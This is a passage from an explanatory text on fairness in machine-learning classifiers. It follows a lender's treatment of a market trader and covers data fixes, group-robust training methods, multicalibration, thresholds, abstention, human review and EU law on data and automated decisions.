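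The excess gap can also shrink for the wrong reason. If FP_g is the share of a group's answers that the program wrongly gives the top score, and FN_g is the share to which it wrongly denies it, then

excess gap = (FP_others − FP_learners) + (FN_learners − FN_others)

A program that gives more top scores to weak answers by English learners will reduce this figure even if it still misses the same good answers. The published results don't separate the top scores newly given to weak answers from those newly given to good ones, so they don't show how many students would have received a fairer score.

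BRIDGE addresses a shortage of examples, and it assumes that a student's knowledge can be separated from their style. This is plausible for short science answers, but less so for a language exam, where the examiner also assesses wording. Wang and colleagues did not test BRIDGE on long essays. If human markers underrate English learners, comparing the program's marks with theirs will not reveal the error.

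### Synthetic chest scans

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* that synthetic images can replace labelled minority data at a ratio of 100 to 1. They adapted Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general image generator, to produce chest CT images for a given age, sex and COVID-19 status. They generated 2,000 images for each of 20 combinations, trained a classifier on these 40,000 images, and then trained it further on 585 real ones.

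The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, averaged 0.83 across ten groups defined by age and sex, and was 0.52 for the worst group. A classifier trained on all 58,499 real training images averaged 0.78, and its coefficient for the worst group was 0.17.

The ratio of 100 to 1 comes from comparing 585 images with 58,499. Both numbers count images of everybody, so the ratio does not describe minority data. More importantly, the generator had learned from another 62,829 labelled real images. With those included, the method used 63,414 real images, more than the baseline did. The researchers also appear to have tested the classifiers on the same images the generator had learned from. If so, the synthetic training images may have contained details of the test patients. A fairer experiment would also train the baseline on the real images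 the generator learned from, and test both classifiers on new patients.

The comparisons between uses of the synthetic images are more convincing, because the same generator produced all of them. When the researchers mixed 500 real images with the 40,000 synthetic ones instead of training on them in sequence, the score for the worst group was only 0.16. Synthetic images with the same mix of people as the real data also worked less well than balanced ones. However, the balanced set had equal numbers of healthy and infected patients in every group, which may explain some of the benefit. The balance by age is also doubtful. In the synthetic sets the researchers checked, a separate classifier recognised the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of images, where guessing would give 20%.

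A hospital with a few hundred images could not train such a generator itself. It could use the one Ibrahim and colleagues published, but they tested it on only one dataset. No generator can supply a fact that nobody recorded. If the lender has no data on savings clubs, it can't learn from synthetic traders whether club members repay.

### Adding features

The lender has to ask new questions to distinguish people whose records are identical. It can start by interviewing traders with the same record but different outcomes, then test the most promising questions on past borrowers. If the answers improve predictions for people outside that sample, it adds the questions to the form. Old records won't contain the answers, so the lender must contact more past borrowers or wait until new loans are repaid or default. Filling the gaps with estimates would again treat Nadia like everyone else with the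 same record.

A new feature can also help some members of the group more than others. A question about rent helps Nadia, but a trader who lives with her sister has no rent to report, and the classifier may count the blank against her.

Adding features also divides a small group into smaller ones. Rolf and colleagues found that including group membership as a feature can make results for a scarce group deteriorate more severely, probably because the classifier has too few examples to learn what membership means. A lender that adds questions may therefore also need data on more traders.

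### Relabelling

The annotators who found false labels in the sample of the lender's records can then correct the rest, including the records used to set the threshold and test the classifier. If there are too many to check, the annotators can start with those where a different label could change a decision.

Checking labels for errors can't help if they accurately record the wrong quantity. The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied needed a label based on health instead of cost.

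Shahbazi and colleagues describe an easier method called data massaging, which changes labels without checking them. A simple classifier ranks people by how likely they seem to belong in the opposite class, and the developer relabels those at the top. In the usual version, the developer relabels some defaults as repayments in the disadvantaged group, and the same number of repayments as defaults in the other group, until both groups have the same repayment rate.

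In the reweighing example, massaging would change the labels of 28 traders and 28 salaried borrowers, giving both groups a rate of 76%. Only 16 of the traders' labels were false, so at least 12 of the 28 changes to them would be wrong. If the salaried borrowers' labels were correct, all 28 changes to those would be wrong too. Massaging is easier to defend when there is good reason to believe the true rates are equal, but the lender would need evidence for that too.

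### Privacy, consent and surveillance

Several of these corrections require more information about people for whom the system already works badly. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can subject a group to surveillance or bypass its consent. In 2019, the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had sought out people with darker skin, so that face recognition would work better for them. The contractors reportedly approached homeless people in Atlanta, among others, and misled some of the people they sought out about the purpose of the scans.

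Consent is also questionable when somebody needs the service. Nadia can hardly refuse to answer questions about her savings club if she needs the loan, and her answers may reveal her ethnicity or religion, or other members' finances. Removing her name does little to hide her identity if she is the only young woman in town with a food stall.

More training photographs of Black women might reduce false matches in face recognition, but a developer that gets them from police files is using pictures of people who were in custody and could not refuse. Some people may also reasonably prefer that a surveillance system not get better at recognising them.

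Developers can reduce these burdens by paying volunteers, limiting the data they keep, and first checking whether the group's share of the data matters. Alloula and colleagues propose such a check but acknowledge that companies could misuse it to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for credit scoring, hiring and marking exams. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and reflect the place and setting of that use.

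The provider must also look for biases that could cause discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent and correct them. It must identify gaps in the data and state its assumptions about what the data measure, which should make it harder to overlook a proxy such as cost.

The article sets no minimum number of records and does not require groups of equal size. Whether 30 traders are "sufficiently representative" therefore depends on the system's purpose. The system's test results on traders would probably be better evidence than traders' share of the data.

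To check whether a classifier misjudges an ethnic minority, a provider usually needs to know who belongs to it. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other sensitive matters. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception where using such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Sex, age and occupation are not specially protected in this way, so a lender can compare traders with salaried applicants under the ordinary data protection rules.

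The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a postponement agreed in May 2026 delayed them until December 2027. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the delay gave AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. It also moved the exception for sensitive data to a new Article 4a, which would extend it to systems that are not high-risk.

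## Correcting the model and the way decisions are made

If the lender cannot get better data, or still misjudges traders after getting it, it can change how it trains the classifier, adjust the classifier's scores, or change how it uses them.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Worst-group training looks for the classifier whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

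min over f of max over g of R_g(f)

In the example with three score bands, refusing the middle band gives error rates of 16.7% for salaried applicants and 38% for traders. Accepting it gives 30% and 14%. Refusal has the lower average error rate across all applicants, but acceptance is better under the worst-group rule because its worst group has an error rate of 30%, compared with 38% under refusal.

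Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical algorithm for this, known as group DRO. It keeps a weight q_g for each group and raises the weights of groups with a high loss:

new q_g = q_g exp(ηR_g) / Σ q_h exp(ηR_h)

Here η controls how fast the weights change, and the sum covers all groups. The algorithm then adjusts the classifier using the new weights and repeats both steps.

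In the middle band, 30% of salaried applicants and 80% of traders repay, and ordinary training gives everyone a score of 36%. The squared loss is then about 0.21 for salaried applicants and 0.35 for traders. If the weights start out equal and η is 1, the traders' weight rises from 0.5 to 0.535. The gradient of the weighted loss is

2 × [0.465 × (0.36 − 0.30) + 0.535 × (0.36 − 0.80)] ≈ −0.415

so a step of size 0.1 raises the score from 36% to about 40%. Further steps move it towards 50%, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. That score is still 20 points too high for the salaried applicants and 30 too low for the traders. If the classifier can't tell the groups apart, all the algorithm can do is share the error out differently.

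Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on tasks where a shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men.

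A large network can memorise all its training examples, which brings the loss close to zero for every group and leaves group DRO with nothing to correct. With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%.

Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight worked nearly as well on both image collections. But on a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, its accuracy for the worst group was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. The fixed weights seem to have put too much emphasis on the rarest group and too little on the others.

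### When nobody has recorded the groups

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by training a first model briefly, recording the training examples it misclassified, and then training a second model on data in which those examples were repeated many times. On Waterbirds, the worst-performing group made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the examples the first model misclassified.

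Across four tasks, this method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. It still needs some group labels so the developer can choose how long to train the first model and how often to repeat the examples it misclassified. Making these choices by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 62.5%. However, 119 images with group labels were enough to choose well.

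Retraining only the last layer, which weighs the features the network has detected to reach a decision, takes less computation than retraining the whole network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on bird pictures in which the background always matched the bird. In the ordinary test, it correctly classified only 38.4% of the group on which it did worst. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, this rose to 94%. The network could evidently recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

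Researchers have discarded a network's last layer and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. This fails if the earlier layers have not kept the necessary information. In one test, each image combined a simple digit with a harder picture of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label in training, the researchers could not reliably recover the vehicle from the network's internal numbers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Training the new last layer on numbers from all the layers improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on several standard tests.

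*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no group labels. It starts with an ordinary classifier and divides each class into "easy" examples, which the classifier gets right, and "hard" ones, which it gets wrong. If the classes are waterbirds and landbirds, the method then trains the network to distinguish easy waterbirds, hard waterbirds, easy landbirds and hard landbirds. A prediction of either kind of waterbird counts as "waterbird". The method can repeat this division, stopping when accuracy on the least accurate discovered group clearly drops.

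The discovered groups match the real ones fairly well. The "hard landbird" output received 82% of the landbirds on water, and the "hard blond" output received 73% of the blond men. The table compares each method's worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training in the same study.

| Method | Group labels it needs | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training data | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% |
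| Repeating the first model's mistakes | A small validation set | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | A small balanced set | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| Discovering latent groups | None | 63.3% → 88.0% | 40.3% → 86.1% |

Improving results for the worst group usually lowers average accuracy. Group DRO lowered the average on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%. The latent-group method lowered it on CelebA from 95.7% to 88.4%, nearly tripling the total number of mistakes. ExMap, an older method that doesn't use group labels, did better than the latent-group method on Waterbirds (92.5%) and slightly worse on CelebA (84.4%). The main advantage of the latent-group method is therefore that it also identifies cases that resemble the hard examples. A lender could send such cases to a loan officer.

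### Why missing features and false labels remain

These methods work against shortcuts because the information needed for a right answer is already in the data. A picture of a waterbird on land still shows the bird, and giving such pictures extra weight makes the background less useful to the classifier. Weighting cannot help a lender distinguish Nadia from a trader who pays nobody if both have the same record.

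A shortage of examples is an intermediate case. Garg and colleagues also tested their method on handwritten digits, with the digit 8 cut to 5% of its usual frequency. The method separated most of the 8s from the other digits, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same (93.9% before and 93.7% after). Retraining the last layer with group labels reached 97.1%, so the few remaining 8s contained some unused information.

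When a classifier has few examples of a group, it can also use what it has learned from related groups. Ahammed and colleagues train a network that, given few pictures of a combination such as brides in red dresses, relies on what it has learned about brides and about red dresses in general. In their tests, this reduced the damage from removing examples of particular pairs, but the general patterns will be wrong wherever the rare combination differs from them.

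False labels can mislead developers who look for neglected groups among a first model's mistakes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training images fit a shortcut, 50 don't, and the first model relies on the shortcut alone. With correct labels, its mistakes are exactly the 50 images that need more weight. If 10% of the labels are false, the model also appears to be wrong about 95 ordinary images, and right about five of the 50. Only 45 of its 140 apparent mistakes (32%) are then images that need more weight, and the second model will mostly learn false labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports this problem on artificial data, where the method of Liu and colleagues mainly gave extra weight to mislabelled examples. On Waterbirds and CelebA with some false labels, that method had significantly lower worst-group accuracy than the paper's own, which is designed to ignore such examples.

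Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. Their method, which gives more weight to training images that resemble a trusted set of examples from the rare groups, still reached 85.3%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also used a trusted set and found only a slight loss of accuracy with up to 40% false labels.

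If the lender's clerks also labelled the trusted set, it would contain the same mistakes about traders. General methods for training with unreliable labels are not a safe substitute. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) found that these methods protected calibration for the larger group when fewer than 25% of labels were false, but that calibration for a group making up 30% of the data remained sensitive even to low levels of error.

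Some gaps do not narrow at all when the training is changed. Dang and colleagues tested reweighting and adversarial training, which penalises a network for using group differences, in their tutoring audit, and neither helped.

### Multicalibration

A lender can also correct the scores of a classifier it has already trained. Calibration by group is a weak requirement, because a lender could satisfy it by giving every trader their group's average score, which would disadvantage the most reliable ones.

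Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger condition called multicalibration. The developer chooses a large collection of groups, which may overlap, such as traders, women, and women under 30 with little debt. For every group S in the collection and every score v,

|Pr(Y = 1 | score = v, person in S) − v| ≤ α

where α is a small permitted error. The algorithm looks for a group and a score that break this rule, shifts the scores of those people, and checks again. In the middle band, it would raise the traders' score from 36% to 80% and lower the salaried applicants' score to 30%. This would also raise the average score of women who are traders, so the algorithm may then have to correct the scores for women.

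Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration can correct existing scores without making them less accurate overall. But the groups must be reasonably large, and the program must be able to identify their members from the recorded features. It can't identify traders who pay their rent on time, for example, if the form doesn't ask about rent. The researchers also say that their method does not address biased data. If the clerks record 45% of certain traders as repaying when 60% do, multicalibration will move their scores to 45%.

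Listing the groups in advance is difficult in practice. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version, used in hundreds of models at Meta, in which the developer lists only the features that matter, such as age and country. In each round, the program trains decision trees on those features and the current score to find where the scores are wrong. It stops when another round no longer improves predictions on held-out data.

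In 24 of 27 live tests, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a simple correction that applies one formula to all scores. It also improved log loss, a common measure of how good probabilities are, in 88.7% of more than 120 other models at Meta. These results are good evidence that multicalibration is practical and needn't reduce accuracy, but they are averages over everybody, so they don't measure how much it helped small groups.

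### Separate thresholds and models

A simpler correction is to leave the scores alone and use a different threshold for each group. A threshold above 36% for salaried applicants and below 36% for traders would accept the traders in the middle band and reject the salaried applicants there, which gives the lowest possible error rate for each group. On American income data, Rosenblatt and Witter found that thresholds designed for equalized odds reduced the larger gap in error rates between two groups from 17 to 8 percentage points, while the overall error rate rose from 22% to 23%.

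A separate threshold can even compensate for false labels if the lender knows how common they are. If the clerks miss a quarter of all traders' repayments, a recorded repayment rate of 37.5% means 50% actually repay, so the lender can lower the traders' threshold from 50% to 37.5%. But a threshold can't separate two traders with identical scores. Separate models for each group are more flexible, since the same feature can count differently in each, but each model has fewer examples to learn from.

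The lender can probably use occupation in this way, although the rule could still be indirect discrimination if it disadvantaged a protected group. Using race or sex is much riskier. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and US credit law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. In the EU, a lower threshold for one ethnic group would normally be direct discrimination against everyone else, and the exceptions for positive action are narrow. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting premiums by sex, even though the risks for men and women can differ.

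Different cut-offs for different groups are more acceptable in medicine, where many hospitals already use a lower one for women in a blood test for heart attacks. Group DRO avoids part of the legal problem because the finished classifier doesn't need a person's group as an input. A court might still object to using group labels in training.

### Levelling down

The lender could also close a gap by treating the better-served group worse. It now refuses 120 of 390 creditworthy salaried applicants (31%) and 35 of 62 creditworthy traders (56%). If it refused another 100 creditworthy salaried applicants, the false negative rates would be equal, but no trader would be better off.

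Philosophers call this levelling down, and the objection to it is that equality seems worthless if it benefits nobody. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that many fairness methods level down by default, because they reward a smaller gap regardless of how it came about. In 2022, Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found that existing methods for image classifiers often narrowed gaps by making performance worse for every group, with the largest drop in the group that had been doing best.

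One reply is that equality matters in itself, so something is gained even if no individual benefits. This is hard to accept when the result is a missed tumour. A better reply is that somebody does gain when resources are limited. If a hospital has 100 places in a care programme, turning away one patient makes room for another. A third reply is that a temporary loss for everybody can pressure a company to improve. For example, suspending a face search system that is accurate only for white people would give its maker a reason to fix it. This works only if a fix is possible and the company bears some of the loss.

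Worst-group training does not reward harming the better-served group, though it may allow such harm in order to help the other. On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by almost 28 points. People can reasonably disagree about this trade, but it is not levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum level of performance for every group, which a developer can't meet by making another group's results worse.

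### Abstaining when the model is unsure

A classifier can abstain from uncertain cases and pass them to a person. This reduces the error rate among the remaining decisions, but it can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a lender's classifier is wrong about 200 of 1,000 salaried applicants (20%) and 30 of 100 traders (30%). It abstains on 300 salaried applicants and 20 traders, and would have been wrong about half of each. Among the rest, it is wrong about 50 of 700 salaried applicants (7%) and 20 of 80 traders (25%). Both groups have lower error rates, but the gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 18.

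The gap grows because the classifier makes many of its errors about traders with high confidence, which is typical when a classifier has learned a false rule or false labels. In 2020, Erik Jones and colleagues found that abstaining widened existing accuracy gaps between groups across five image and text datasets, and sometimes lowered accuracy for a group.

The results of Rosenblatt and Witter are less discouraging, but still give little reason to expect abstention to make decisions fairer. On the income data, the best method abstained on about 17% of people and lowered the error rate from 22% to 18%. The gap between groups in positive prediction rates rose from 18 to 19 percentage points and the gap in error rates fell from 17 to 15, but both changes were smaller than the variation between runs. On other datasets, abstaining sometimes narrowed the gap in positive predictions and sometimes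 widened it, much as abstaining at random did.

Abstention is more useful when the classifier has too little data about a group, provided its uncertainty is visible. If scores for traders vary widely because the lender has data on only four of them, it makes sense to give their applications to a loan officer. The lender should still check how long these applicants wait, since a trader who waits a month may miss the chance to buy the stock she wanted.

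### Human review and the right to contest

A reviewer needs information that the classifier lacked. A loan officer who sees only Nadia's form and her score has no better way to recognise a good payer, and may defer to the score. If Nadia can show her rent receipts, the officer can correct an error caused by missing information. The reviewer must also not share the error that needs correcting, so a clerk who records traders' late payments as defaults is a poor choice. Reviewers would probably defer less if they made a provisional decision before seeing the score, and counting how often they overrule the classifier for each group would show whether the review has any effect.

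Nadia can ask for a review only if she knows that a classifier was involved and why it counted against her. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. If the reason is "insufficient credit history", she can bring evidence about her rent, and if it is "irregular deposits", she can explain how her trade works. Reasons help much less when the labels are false, because the mistakes are in other people's records and everything the lender has recorded about Nadia may be correct. Somebody has to audit the labels as well.

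Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

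The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights fairly broadly. In December 2023 it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a system used their data, and that a bare formula is not enough. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that companies may rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. Britain relaxed its version in a 2025 law, which permits more automated decisions as long as people can contest them.

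Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that seriously affect a person, even if a human took part in them, but it does not itself entitle the person to have the decision changed. The right was due to apply from August 2026. The Commission's proposal to postpone the high-risk rules did not list Article 86, but it did include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of the right before December 2027.

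### Declining to use a classifier

Sometimes the best correction is not to use the classifier. In 2023, Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector of AI-written text. The university had calculated that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers its students submitted in 2022, and also cited evidence of bias against non-native writers. Several American cities, starting with San Francisco in 2019, have banned their police from using face recognition.

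The case for not using a classifier is strongest when mistakes do serious harm, nobody can measure the error rate for the people most at risk, and the affected person has little chance of getting a mistake corrected. It also depends on what would replace the classifier. A loan officer who distrusts market traders may refuse more of them than a bad classifier would, so the lender should test its officers' decisions by group as well. The lender can also use the classifier only for salaried applicants and interview traders until it has enough evidence about them.

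The table shows which kinds of failure each remedy can address. Where a remedy can't help, the lender usually has to correct the data instead.

| Remedy | Ignorance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training | Some help with scarce examples, none with missing features | Reduces shortcuts and rules that fit only the dominant group, but learns false labels |
| Repeating mistakes or discovering latent groups | Little help | Reduces shortcuts, but false labels can mislead it |
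| Retraining the last layer | Helps only if the network has already learned the right features | Reduces shortcuts |
| Borrowing from related groups | Helps with scarce examples | No help, and can spread a false rule |
| Multicalibration | Helps only groups that are large enough and identifiable from the data | Corrects scores that are wrong for a group, but reproduces false labels |
| Separate thresholds | Cannot separate people with the same score | Offsets scores that are too low or too high for a group, if the size of the error is known |
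| Abstention | Helps if the uncertainty is visible | Little help with confident mistakes |
| Human review | Helps if the reviewer gets new information | Helps if the reviewer does not share the error |
| Reasons and a right to contest | Lets a person supply missing facts | Can expose a misread feature, but rarely false labels |
| Declining to use the classifier | Avoids the failure, if the alternative is better informed | Avoids the failure, if the alternative is less biased |
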